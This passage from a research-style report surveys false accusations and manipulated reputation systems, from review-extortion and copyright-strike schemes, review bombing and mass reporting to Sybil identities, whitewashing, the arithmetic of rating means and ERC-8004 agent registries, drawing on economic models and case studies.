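| One agent in five can, and nobody investigates | 0 for that agent, 0.8 for the others | 0.32 | 0.32 |

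The last row comes from a version of the model in which only some agents can commit to a threat. The principal's best response is to weaken the punishment that any agent can trigger. This limits what extortionists can demand, but it also limits what the principal can credibly promise honest agents, so they work less too.

The model's most questionable assumption is probably that agents carry out their threats. An agent who will never meet the principal again gains nothing by punishing a refusal. Barron and Guo show that similar results hold if agents dislike breaking their word, or if they bargain with the principal over the message. Agents who strictly prefer to tell the truth would not extort anyone.

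Barron and Guo cite a 2019 investigation of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and discouraged refund requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained. The model implies that Airbnb should check whether the accommodation matched the listing instead of focusing on the guest's behavior. Guests would then have a reason to fabricate evidence against hosts, as Barron and Guo point out, so the check has to be hard to manipulate.

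Long relationships offer another defence, because the two sides can reward or punish each other directly. The principal can refuse to pay an idle worker if she expects this to improve their future dealings. This defence failed at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s, where workers used the threat of formal grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use. Barron and Guo attribute the failure to weak relationships between managers and workers.

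### Copyright strikes and one-star reviews

In early 2019, an extortionist filed false copyright claims against small YouTube channels that made videos about the game *Minecraft*. When YouTube receives a formally valid claim, it normally removes the video and gives the channel a strike. Three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. After two strikes, the extortionist offered to withdraw the claims for money and threatened to file a third if the owners didn't pay.

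In the payoff condition, π was close to 1 because the sanction came before any serious check, and filing cost almost nothing. A channel owner could dispute a claim, but restoring a video this way usually took more than a week and required giving the accuser the owner's name and address. US law makes people liable for copyright notices they know to be false. YouTube sued a Nebraska man under this law in August 2019, and he settled that October by paying $25,000 and apologising. The penalty L therefore existed, but imposing it required a platform willing to identify and sue the reporter.

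Extortionists who target local businesses usually post bad reviews before they ask for money. They flood a business's profile with fake one-star reviews and then demand payment, often through a messaging app, according to Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president of trust and safety (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). This order makes the threat more believable, because the owner can see that the extortionist is able to do damage and is offering to remove reviews that already exist.

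Google added a form for reporting this kind of extortion in October 2025. In its help page, *Report negative review extortion scams on your Business Profile*, Google advises owners not to pay, because payment encourages further attempts and doesn't guarantee that the reviews will disappear. Google asks for screenshots of the demand, links to the reviews and any contact details for the people responsible. A month later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Negative Review Extortion Scams Reporting Form Seems To Work* (2025) relayed an encouraging but anecdotal account from someone who had used the form and seen all the fake reviews removed.

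In April 2026 Google said it had also improved its automatic detection. When it detects a sudden spike in spam reviews, it will remove them, pause new reviews, alert the business's owner and show visitors a notice explaining the pause (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews that broke its rules in 2025 and published over a billion others. These figures don't show how many of the blocked or removed reviews involved extortion, or how many fake ones Google missed.

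The attacks have continued. *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks* (Chen, June 2026) reports that an electrical appliances chain in Singapore received many suspected fake reviews, along with offers to remove them for payment. The offers came from callers who used showroom numbers listed on the chain's Google profile.

Google uses the form to examine the reporter's conduct, roughly as Barron and Guo recommend. But Google restricts it to cases where someone has asked for money or favours, and the owner needs evidence of the demand. A competitor who posts the same fake reviews without asking for anything leaves no such evidence, so the owner has to dispute them through the ordinary process. A pause also blocks honest reviews while it lasts.

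Real customers can make threats too. Etsy forbids buyers from using a negative review to force a refund, but Barron and Guo note that such policies have limited reach over threats made outside the platform's messaging system. These cases are harder to judge than a flood of fake accounts, because a dissatisfied customer who asks for a refund and mentions a review may be telling the truth.

### Why waiting for several accusations can fail

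When the penalty is severe, waiting for more than one accusation to guard against lies can make accusations almost worthless as evidence, as Pei and Strulovici (2019) show in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*.

Their model has a potential offender, such as a manager, and at least two potential victims. With two employees, the manager can abuse either, both or neither. Each employee knows only what happened to them and decides separately whether to accuse the manager. An accuser suffers retaliation if the manager is not convicted. Some employees have private reasons to want the manager convicted, whatever the manager did. A judge convicts when the accusations make it likely enough that the manager committed *at least one* offence.

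If the penalty is very large compared with what the manager gains from an offence, then in equilibrium the judge convicts only when both employees accuse the manager. If one accusation could be enough for a conviction, two would make it certain, and the risk would deter the manager completely. The judge would then know that all accusations were false and would never convict, which would remove the deterrent.

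This gives the manager a reason to abuse no more than one of them. An abused employee can infer that the other was probably left alone and will probably stay silent. Victims therefore become less willing to accuse the manager, because they would face a high risk of retaliation for little chance of a conviction. An employee who has a grudge but has not been abused can infer that the other may well have been. A false accusation then has a better chance of finding support, so such an employee becomes more willing to make one.

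As the penalty grows, the accusations carry almost no information, and the probability of an offence approaches the judge's standard of proof. If the judge requires 90% certainty, the manager offends about 90% of the time, because uninformative accusations can justify a conviction only if guilt was already that likely. With more witnesses, the judge convicts only if all of them accuse the manager, and even a unanimous accusation becomes weaker evidence as their number grows. But with only one potential witness, a heavier penalty makes the report more informative and offences rarer.

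One remedy is to reduce the penalty. With an intermediate penalty, a single accusation is sometimes enough for a conviction, and a manager who has abused one employee has less reason to spare the other. A victim can then expect support from the other employee, so reports become more credible and fewer managers offend, but those who do tend to have more victims. A smaller penalty should also discourage false reports by rivals, since it reduces G.

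The other remedy is to judge each accusation separately and convict only if a *specific* offence is likely enough. Each accusation then adds the same amount to the chance of conviction, and employees no longer have to guess what others will do. But the results can look unfair. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) give the example of a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two independent offences. The defendant is 96% likely to be guilty of at least one, yet a judge who requires 90% for a specific offence must acquit. The same judge would convict someone who faces a single charge and is 91% likely to be guilty of it.

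The 2021 version of the paper is less favourable to separate judgement. Pei and Strulovici (2021) look for the rule that minimises the expected number of offences while keeping the share of wrongful convictions below a chosen limit. Separate judgement is best when few witnesses have a reason to lie and the limit is high. Otherwise, requiring both accusations is better.

The index R measures honesty and is higher when fewer witnesses would gain from a false accusation. If at most 10% of convictions may be wrongful, separate judgement is better only when R exceeds 5.5. Below that, even the best rule leaves about 0.9 expected offences out of a possible two. At R = 20, this falls to about 0.5. A marketplace full of rivals probably has a low R, so the result gives little support for acting on single accusations there. But requiring both accusations would convict innocent people almost as often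 as guilty ones. Neither rule accounts for a liar who files several accusations under different names.

### Hiding whether a report caused the penalty

Retaliation discourages reporting even when there is only one witness. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a principal who relies on a monitor to report a misbehaving agent. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported, and knows when to carry out the threat. The monitor may therefore stop reporting if the principal responds too closely to reports.

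The solution is to make the response less revealing. If a factory inspector visited only factories with a complaint, a visit would prove that somebody had complained. Suppose the inspector instead visits 70% of the factories with a complaint and 30% of those without one. A visit then multiplies the odds that somebody complained by only 7/3. The manager has to retaliate against many employees who didn't complain or leave some of those who did unpunished. But the inspector also wastes some visits and ignores some valid complaints.

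This approach works better for investigations than for sanctions, because random sanctions would hurt innocent people and teach observers rules that the group does not hold. The approach also conflicts with the kind of public sanction record that Vinitsky and colleagues describe, in which every entry names the punishing agent.

A guilty party can use a public record to retaliate against the people who expose it, by falsely reporting them. Barron and Guo mention allegations that the bank Wells Fargo punished employees who spoke up about fraud by falsely reporting them for unethical behaviour to FINRA, a US financial regulator. FINRA then shared the information with prospective employers.

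### Does deterring false reports silence true ones?

Raising L can deter liars, and some simulations of AI agents penalize reporters for rejected reports, but truthful reporters face the same penalty. Suppose that a victim values the offender's punishment at 2, while a rival would gain 10 from it. If filing a report subtracts 0.1 from the reporter's payoff and having it rejected subtracts another 10, the rival needs a 51% chance of success to expect a net gain, while the victim needs 84%. The penalty is a stronger deterrent for whoever has less to gain, who may well be the honest reporter.

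A rejected accusation is also poor evidence that the accuser lied. Pei and Strulovici cite US figures showing that only 16% of harassment charges filed in 2017 led to a favourable outcome for the person who filed them. A penalty for every unsuccessful charge would have punished everyone else who filed, including people who told the truth but could not prove it. Cheng and Hsiaw (2020), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, cite FBI statistics in which authorities classed 6% of rape cases as "unfounded" in 2008. They think even this figure overstates fabrication, because it includes truthful reports that did not meet the legal definition.

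Penalising only reports that a verifier shows to be false would be safer. If a verifier exposes 30% of false reports, the rival above faces an expected penalty of 3 and needs a 31% chance of success. A truthful victim whom the verifier never mistakes for a liar needs only 5%. This deters the rival less than penalising every rejected report would, but it barely discourages the victim from reporting. It depends on the verifier rarely mistaking an unproven report for a false one.

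Removing the penalty altogether would not bring in every true report. In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, many employees have experiences with the same manager, but each knows only their own, and reporting is risky unless others also report. Employees report only experiences worse than a certain threshold, and they set it too high for their collective good exactly when misconduct is widespread. The manager's behaviour can be an open secret, and nearly everyone can have had the same bad experience, yet almost nobody reports it because they can't be sure that others will.

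Cheng and Hsiaw's findings partly support public records. They find that public awareness of misconduct encourages people to report, because each knows the others have seen the same information. Rewards for successful reports can also help if they are the right size, but excessive rewards lead people to report a broader range of behaviour. The employees in the model report what they believe they experienced, so the model can't show how many fabricated reports a reward would attract. In the payoff condition, such a reward adds to G.

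Pei and Strulovici consider a different reward, paid to an employee who is the only one to accuse the manager. It compensates the employee for the risk of retaliation, and if the penalty for the offender is large enough, it can make reports almost as informative as those of a single witness. However, somebody has to fund the reward, and the manager and the employees could then profit by colluding to collect it.

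## Mass accusation through review bombing and mass reporting

Review bombing means posting many low ratings of one target within a short time, usually to punish the people behind it. Most academic definitions also require coordination, but outsiders often can't tell whether the ratings were coordinated.

In September 2008, Electronic Arts released the game *Spore* with copy protection that limited buyers to three installations. Benenson (2008), in *Spore losing the DRM Fight*, counted 14 one-star reviews on Amazon and six with four or five stars. The one-star reviewers said they would not buy the game because of the copy protection, which Benenson conceded was not quite a review of the game. Even in this early case, Benenson wondered whether the reviews were a campaign or a spontaneous reaction.

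The website Boing Boing picked up the post. Kotaku followed with *Amazon Reviewers Do Not Take Kindly To Spore's DRM* when Spore had just over 100 Amazon reviews, nearly 90 of them with one star. When the blogger Mathew Ingram checked later, the game had more than 1,600 negative ratings and a one-star average. According to Ribeiro's *Defusing the Bomb* (2026), an Ars Technica article about these reviews contains one of the earliest documented uses of the term "review bombing".

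### How a burst grows

A typical review bombing begins outside the review site, on a forum or chat server where people share a grievance and somebody calls for bad reviews. The displayed score falls, journalists write about it, and their articles bring in more reviewers, including some who want to defend the target.

A small number of negative reviews can visibly lower a rating. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, asks reviewers whether they recommend a game and turns the share of positive answers into a label. A game is "Very Positive" from 80%, "Mostly Positive" from 70%, "Mixed" from 40% and "Mostly Negative" from 20%, though Steam also uses some factors that it doesn't disclose. If a game has 10,000 reviews and 82% are positive, another 251 negative reviews would push it below 80% and lower its label to "Mostly Positive".

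Steam also shows a separate score for recent reviews, which is much easier to move. If that score normally covers 200 reviews, also 82% positive, adding the same 251 negative reviews lowers it to 36%, or "Mostly Negative".

### Review bombing on Steam

Ribeiro's master's dissertation covers 157,825 Steam games and more than 103 million reviews. Ribeiro relied on Steam's labels to find review bombings. Steam's software flags any unusual surge in reviews, and moderators then read the reviews. If they decide that the reviews are about something unrelated to whether future buyers will enjoy the game, they mark the period as "off-topic".

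Ribeiro read the reviews of the 118 games Steam had marked and excluded 29 games. In 16 of them the surge of reviews was mostly positive, and in seven the reviewers shared no off-topic complaint. Four had marked periods of more than three years, which were probably errors. The other two had too few reviews to have been review-bombed, including *Chicken Bomb*, which had six.

That left 89 games, about one in 940 of those with reviews. The marked periods contain 292,916 reviews, about 0.3% of the total.

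These figures understate how common bombing is, because they include only bombings that Steam considered off-topic, and the earliest dates from 2018. In 2024, players of *Helldivers 2* posted over 200,000 negative reviews within days after Sony announced that they would have to link a PlayStation Network account. Ribeiro describes this episode, but it can't be among the 89, because the bombings of 2022 and 2023 account for 208,590 of the 292,916 reviews, which leaves only 84,326 for all other years. Steam's moderators presumably thought an account requirement was relevant to buyers.

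The number of review bombings rose from 11 in 2021 to 38 in 2022, probably because several developers took sides over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It fell to nine in 2023, but one of them, against *War Thunder*, brought in about 100,000 reviews over 44 days. The game's developer had made it harder to get in-game items without paying.

Most marked periods lasted between 10 and 100 days, and 88% of the bombings came more than a year after the game's release. Most of the targets were otherwise well reviewed. About 80% of them had fewer than 20% negative reviews outside the marked periods, but the median share during a bombing was above 50%. The share of negative reviews was otherwise fairly stable over a game's life, which suggests that the damage is usually temporary. But Ribeiro did not measure how quickly scores recovered or what happened to sales.

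Few participants in Steam review bombings look like habitual attackers. Only about 10% of the 260,439 participants posted in more than one bombing. Reviewers must have acquired the game on Steam, and the median reviewer during a bombing had played for about 125 hours, compared with about 100 hours for other reviewers. But these figures include everyone who posted during a period marked as a bombing, and 43% of the reviews from those periods were positive, so some participants were reviewing the game as usual or defending it.

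Ribeiro also used software to group the reviews by topic. Accusations of fraud and demands for refunds made up about three-quarters of the negative reviews that fell under one of the listed topics, and they appeared in 87 of the 89 games. Many of these reviewers seem to have been angry about something else. After the developer of *Euro Truck Simulator 2* made a statement about a war, one reviewer told it to stay out of politics and then asked about a refund. Someone who reads only the accusations of fraud may wrongly conclude that the company cheats its customers.

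Low scores can also express opposite norms. Players of *Feed the Cups* punished its developer for making sexist remarks in an interview, while some reviewers of *Killing Floor* punished its publisher for parting with a chief executive who had supported an anti-abortion law in Texas. Reviewers also bombed five of CD Projekt Red's games, including the years-old *The Witcher 3*, over the company's position on the war. An observer who sees only the score can't tell which kind of conduct the crowd objected to, or whether it had anything to do with the game.

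Without Steam's labels, bombings are hard to detect. Ribeiro divided each game's history into 30-day blocks, excluded those with few negative reviews and trained several programs to recognise bombings in the rest. The best one found 69% of blocks that overlapped a bombing, and about 68% of its alarms were correct. The most useful clues were reviews about unusual subjects, a high share of negative reviews and a sudden change from the previous block, all of which a bad update could easily produce.

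### Counter-bombing

In counter-bombing, supporters of a target post inflated ratings to cancel out a bombing. The best-documented case is *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror game that Sony released on 19 June 2020. Its opponents disliked its two female leads and its same-sex romance. Trailers had revealed some of this, so the opponents had time to organise before the release, probably on anonymous forums such as 4chan.

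They did so on Metacritic, a website that publishes average ratings from critics and from the public. Unlike Steam, it let people rate a game without owning it. The public's average rating for the game started below 5 out of 10 and settled at about 5.7 after 40 days, compared with about 7 for a typical game.

*Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) analysed the 51,120 English reviews among 65,466 collected. About 70% had a score of 0, 1 or 10. Most of the very low scores came in the first four to six days, while the very high ones were spread over a longer period and later outnumbered them. Some people who gave a 10 admitted that the game did not deserve it and said they wanted to offset the review bombing.

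Cantone and colleagues then listed words for each of four topics and assigned a review to a topic if it contained at least one word from that topic's list, so a review could belong to several topics.

| Topic mentioned | Reviews | Mean score | Share giving 10 | Share giving 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,126 | 3.05 | 15% | 55% |
| LGBTQ themes, including slurs | 5,039 | 4.20 | 24% | 43% |
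| Other people's opinions | 20,060 | 5.93 | 39% | 27% |
| Technical qualities | 36,547 | 5.06 | 30% | 34% |

Reviews that mentioned politics were the most hostile, but far more reviews discussed other people's opinions, for example by accusing professional critics of bias or the bombers of bigotry. Other people's opinions were the only topic with more tens than zeros and ones, and Cantone and colleagues see such opinions as the main reason counter-bombing grew. Even among reviews that used technical language, 64% gave an extreme score. The word lists can't show which side a reviewer was on, so a review that mentioned politics may have been complaining about the bombers.

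Counter-bombers are at a disadvantage when a game is good. If the average is 7, a zero is seven points below it and a ten is three points above, so it takes seven tens to cancel three zeros. Even successful counter-bombing would not make the score informative again, because the average would depend mainly on the relative size of the two camps. Muchnik and colleagues saw a milder version of counter-bombing after the false downvotes on the news site they studied.

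Fake accounts do not seem to explain much of what happened. About 79% of the reviewers had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic, but these newcomers gave slightly higher scores than experienced users (5.15 against 4.63). Cantone and colleagues found 1,722 reviews with suspicious names or text, less than 4% of the total, although Metacritic may already have deleted others. They warn that other bombings may not provoke a counter-bombing.

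Political motives may be less typical than this case suggests. In *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, Coronado-Blázquez (2024) looked at 68 PC games that critics had rated at least four points higher than users had. The words most characteristic of the hostile reviews concerned particular companies, money, disappointing remakes and broken promises. No political or LGBTQ terms stood out. However, a four-point gap is a crude test, because it can also pick out games that critics overrated or that were badly broken at release.

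### Effects on sales and play

*Spore* sold a million copies within weeks of its release, according to *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit* (Los Angeles Times, 2008), but it might have sold more without the one-star reviews. Electronic Arts apologised and let buyers activate the game on more computers, and the reviews may have contributed to that change of policy.

An undated, self-published analysis by juliusfrank11 tried to measure the effect of review bombing on player numbers. It covered about 70 popular Steam games, each with at least one week of unusually bad ratings. For each game, a statistical model forecast the number of players after that week from the number before it.

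Excluding extreme cases, player numbers over the next five weeks were below forecast by an average of 15% of the actual number, though the median game had 1% more players than forecast. Over 25 weeks, the average shortfall was 17% and the median shortfall was 6%. A few games apparently lost many players, while the typical game lost few or none.

Even the losses may have had another cause. The analysis counted any sufficiently bad week as a bombing, and an unpopular update can drive players away whether or not they leave bad reviews. The author did not examine sales directly, but mentions earlier case studies that found little effect on them.

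Review bombing may work more through embarrassment than through lost customers. Sony dropped its account requirement for *Helldivers 2* within days after players review-bombed the game. It's hard to say how much the scores themselves mattered, because the reviews also showed publicly how many customers were angry.

### Getting a platform to remove something

In mass reporting, many accounts report the same post or person to get a platform to remove the target. Unlike a review bomb, this only has to influence the platform, not the public. Other users usually see neither the reports nor the reason for the removal, so they have little chance to object, whereas people countering a review bomb can see the score they are trying to correct.

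In *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, Zhang, Xu and Liu (2024) describe how a local government office in eastern China used the method. They spent three months in 2022 at the office, the internet regulator of a district with more than half a million residents, and interviewed 42 current and former staff members. Its seven formal employees had to monitor more than 60 social media platforms and deal with criticism before their superiors noticed it, but they lacked the technology, staff and power to do this through official channels.

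The office therefore organised about 100 people to pose as ordinary users and report posts. In one week, the platforms removed 286 (95%) of the 301 posts the group targeted.

That figure doesn't show how many of the posts broke a rule, or how many the platforms would have removed after a single report. Still, the office had an obvious reason to target accurate posts. Zhang and colleagues explain that local governments want to protect their image, while higher levels of government sometimes tolerate criticism of local officials because they learn from it. Much of the work of local offices concerns complaints about problems like noise and pollution. When a local office gets such a complaint removed, it may be hiding a real problem from its superiors as well as the public.

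A few reports can be enough to get an account suspended if they allege something that platforms take especially seriously. In December 2021, Twitter suspended 268 accounts that supported the Tanzanian government. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *The New Copyright Trolls* (2021), some of them had accused Tanzanian activists of copyright infringement, using fabricated evidence that the activists had copied their posts from elsewhere. Twitter suspended at least two of the activists and later reinstated them.

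The accused could contest a complaint only by handing over personal information, like the YouTube channel owners who received false copyright strikes. This was dangerous for anonymous critics of the government. "They wanted to unmask me," one target said in the BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'*. False reports can therefore intimidate people even when the platform would reverse the penalty on appeal. The digital rights group Access Now told the BBC that it had dealt with nine cases in which somebody used copyright complaints against Tanzanian accounts.

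In August 2020, Facebook suspended a network in Pakistan whose members used pages and private groups to coordinate reports against critics of Islam and of the Pakistani government.

Governments that can issue orders to a platform have less need for false reports. Access Now's *Tanzanian authorities and Meta must reverse course and respect human rights* says that access to X (formerly Twitter) has been blocked in Tanzania since May 2025. That December, Meta restricted the accounts of two prominent activists at the request of the country's communications regulator. The Chinese district office turned to mass reporting because it couldn't issue such orders.

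### Honest anger and misleading scores

Many review bombers are real customers who mean what they write. Their ratings express real anger, but they mislead anyone who takes the score as a measure of quality. In 2019, for instance, players gave *Borderlands 2* bad reviews because its sequel would be sold only in a rival store, although *Borderlands 2* itself was no worse than before.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Spore War* accepted low ratings from people who had had trouble with the game's copy protection, but objected to a concerted effort to drag down the score. This distinction between individual and collective protest is hard to defend if every participant is sincere. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a boycott deters a cheating seller only because buyers who weren't cheated join in. But those buyers agree on what the seller did wrong, while readers can't tell from a one-star average what the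 offence was.

Platforms mostly try to keep the score useful as a guide to quality. Steam leaves reviews from a marked period out of a game's score by default, but it warns visitors about the period and lets them choose to include those reviews. Metacritic makes the public wait 36 hours after a game's release before rating it, and it deletes some reviews. Google removed about 100,000 reviews of the trading app Robinhood in 2021, after the app intervened in a wave of stock trading organised on Reddit.

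In *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent*, Wirzburger (2026) argues that such measures suppress legitimate protest. Some customers consider a company's labour practices or politics when deciding what to buy, and a platform can't decide for them that these are irrelevant. Vague terms such as "off-topic" and "inauthentic" also make it easy to treat dissent as abuse. Wirzburger accepts that harassment and disinformation need attention, but wants platforms to explain their decisions and to separate harmful speech from useful speech.

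Steam's record supports the complaint about vagueness. Its moderators marked the *War Thunder* protest as off-topic, although prospective players would probably want to know that progress had become more expensive. They apparently did not mark the *Helldivers 2* protest. The Robinhood reviews are similar, since someone choosing a trading app has good reason to care when it might restrict trading.

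The filter is also imprecise, because it covers a whole period and drops ordinary reviews along with the protest. But visitors can still see what happened, whereas deletion removes the evidence they would need to judge whether the platform acted fairly.

Metacritic deleted 635 of 1,835 written reviews of *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, a 2025 game with a Black samurai as one of its two heroes. In *Representation, Resistance, and Moderation*, Tapscott, Justicia and colleagues (2026) identified the deleted reviews by repeatedly copying the game's Metacritic page during its first month. The deleted reviews averaged 27 out of 100 and the remaining ones 63, so the deletions raised the average by about 12 points. Most of the largest groups of deleted reviews attacked the samurai or the game's supposed "woke" agenda. A smaller group accused Metacritic of censorship, which readers had no good way to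 check because the site's rules are opaque.

The waiting period did not prevent the bombing. Most of the reviews still arrived on the first day, although the game takes between 34 and 64 hours to finish. A longer wait might give more people time to play before they rate a game, but it would not stop protests that start years later, as most on Steam did.

Cantone and colleagues also oppose relying on suppression. They argue that once the press has reported a bombing, the platform's reputation has already suffered, and removing reviews can look like proof of bias. They found that reviews combining moral and technical judgements had some of the richest vocabulary, so a platform that removed all moral judgements would lose some of its more careful reviews.

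Cantone and colleagues suggest letting people rate a product both before and after its release, and keeping the two scores separate. Readers could then see how much of the hostility came before anyone had tried the product, and a rush of new accounts before release would be easier to notice. Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, instead removed its pre-release ratings. They also suggest having experienced users judge reviews that the platform assigns to them, and weighting each review by those judgements. They did not test either idea, and the users judging the reviews could be split into the same two camps.

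## Fake identities and the price of moving a score

Reviewers on Steam need a copy of the game, so a large review bombing there usually takes many people. Where accounts are free, one person can produce the same burst of bad ratings with fake accounts, known as Sybil identities. The damage then depends mainly on how much each extra identity costs and how far each extra rating moves the score.

### Telling identities apart without an authority

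Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether the computers on a network can work out for themselves how many separate parties they are dealing with. The model's assumptions favor the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can block other participants or steal their identities. Even so, a participant with no trusted agency to consult can check a new identity only by testing it directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the new one.

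A useful test for fake identities is a task that one party could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur's puzzle takes a lot of trial and error to solve but only one step to check. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's power can pass for 50 participants. The tests must also be simultaneous, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect identities without limit.

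Vouching makes fake identities easier to create. Suppose a newcomer needs five accepted identities to vouch for it. An attacker with the resources of six minimal participants can get five identities accepted, and these can then vouch for any number of others. Honest participants can also vouch for fakes. If 1,000 of them run their tests at different times, even the weakest computer can show a different identity to each group of five and gain 200 identities, each vouched for by five honest participants.

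Douceur concludes that the defence works only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and more vouchers are required than there are dishonest parties. No large open system meets these conditions.

In practice, most systems rely on an authority, sometimes without their designers realising it. A network that identifies its members by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates those addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in how addresses work could remove the protection against fake identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes open environments, where AI agents operate through public infrastructure with no central governing authority. These environments are close to the case Douceur analysed.

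### Scores that treat everyone alike

A system that can't keep fake identities out might still combine reports in a way that makes the fake ones useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* rule can do this, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom, so that swapping two participants' names swaps their scores. Means and complaint counts are symmetric, and Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, point out that scores in the style of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, are too.

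Suppose a market scores its 100 participants using only the pattern of their ratings of one another, and Ann has the highest score. An attacker registers 100 new identities and has them rate one another exactly as the real participants do. The record now consists of two identical halves, so Ann's copy must get the same score as Ann, and the attacker owns an identity that is tied for first place.

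Ann would not be fooled, because nobody she has dealt with has ever dealt with anyone in the copy. A rule that extends trust only along chains of dealings starting with her own contacts gives every identity in the copy a score of zero. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of such rules, based on paths and flows through the network, and give conditions under which the rules resist Sybil identities. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and Gibbons, 2006) relies on the same idea, that an attacker can create many identities but can get few real people to trust them, so only a few links connect the fakes to everyone else.

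Starting from a participant's own contacts is not enough to make a rule safe, though. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. Under such rules, a seller's reputation also depends on who is asking, which is awkward for a public sanction record that is supposed to teach everyone the same rules.

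### What changes when the feedback is negative

An attacker who wants to look good needs at least one identity with a high score, but a false accuser can do without one if the system counts complaints from strangers.

The accuser's identity is also disposable. If a platform penalises a rejected report by lowering the reporter's reputation, an attacker using a fake (Sybil) identity loses only the cost of replacing it, which may be close to zero. A deposit would restore the penalty, but honest reporters would have to pay it too.

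Distrust doesn't pass from person to person the way trust does. If Ann trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carol, Ann has some reason to trust Carol. But Ann learns very little about Carol from an accusation by Ben if she distrusts him. The natural solution is to weigh each complaint by how much Ann trusts the person making it. This gives no weight to complaints from unknown identities, but it also ignores most genuine victims, because they are strangers to Ann too.

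### Starting again under a new name

Identities that are easy to create help the guilty as well as the accusers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study whitewashing, which is changing names to escape a bad reputation. In their game, many players repeatedly meet random partners, occasionally misbehave by mistake and eventually leave. They can change their names at any time. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players until they have built a reputation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation.

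Suppose a seller can save 55 by cheating, after which every customer leaves. If the seller can reopen under a new name and find new customers at once, losing the old ones costs nothing. If buyers pay every new seller 10 less for each of the first six sales, reopening costs 60, which is more than cheating saves, but every honest newcomer loses 60 too.

An entry fee of 60 would have the same effect and would let buyers trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who can't afford it or who expect to earn too little to recover it. Friedman and Resnick also discuss free names that nobody can replace, with encryption to keep the issuer from learning who uses which name. This would stop whitewashing without revealing anyone's identity, but it requires an authority to check that each person gets only one name, and Douceur assumed there was no such authority.

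Dues can also make false reporting harder. If reports from new identities count for little, an attacker has to build up each fake identity before it is worth using. But a real newcomer who is cheated on a first purchase will have trouble getting anyone to listen.

### The arithmetic of a mean

Many public scores are plain means, and the cost of moving one is easy to calculate. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, the ratings add up to nm. To bring the mean to a target τ with one more rating, the new total has to be (n + 1)τ, so the extra rating must be

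v = (n + 1)τ − nm

Suppose an agent has 20 ratings with a mean of 95, and customers avoid any agent below 90. A single rating of −10 would bring the mean to 90. If ratings must lie between 0 and 100, one zero leaves it at 90.5, but a second brings it to 86.4. An agent with 20 ratings and a mean of 85 would need one rating of 190 to reach 90, or ten ratings of 100 if the limits apply.

If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, pushing the mean below the threshold τ takes more than n(m − τ)/τ zeros, and raising it to τ takes at least n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect scores. Raising the mean to the threshold takes about τ/(100 − τ) times as many ratings as lowering it the same distance, or nine times as many at a threshold of 90. The table shows how many ratings each takes, in whole numbers, for an agent with 20 ratings that starts five points above or below the threshold.

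| Threshold | Zeros needed to fall below it | Perfect scores needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2 |
| 70 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 | 2 | 10 |
| 95 | 2 | 20 |

A high threshold makes a good reputation hard to fake and easy to ruin. The damage is also slow to repair. After the two zeros, the first agent needs eight perfect scores to get back to 90, and it must earn them while customers are avoiding it.

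A longer rating history protects a score only in proportion to its length. With 200 ratings instead of 20, the attacker needs 12 zeros instead of two. If the system accepts ratings of any size, a long history doesn't help, because one extreme enough rating can move the mean anywhere. A median would barely change under either attack.

### The ERC-8004 registries

In the ERC-8004 registries for AI agents, identities and ratings are both cheap. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

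The number of agents is a poor measure of how many people are behind them. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets that own agents hold 58.5% of the agents, and on Base 1% hold 54.9%. Some of these wallets belong to platforms that register agents for others, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures who runs the agents. Many of the agents may not do anything. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

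Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it, but an owner can get around this rule by opening a new wallet. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels that the reviewer chooses freely. The standard does not recommend averaging all ratings. Its built-in averaging function requires users to specify which reviewers to include, and its designers expect separate services to judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues report that these services do not exist yet, so they tested whether the mean of all ratings meets four conditions that a trustworthy score would have to satisfy.

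The ratings lack *commensurability*, which means they don't measure the same thing on the same scale. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, some people rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 entries with values above 100 report an agent's revenue. A reviewer who enters 4, meaning four stars out of five, can therefore lower an agent's mean without hostile intent.

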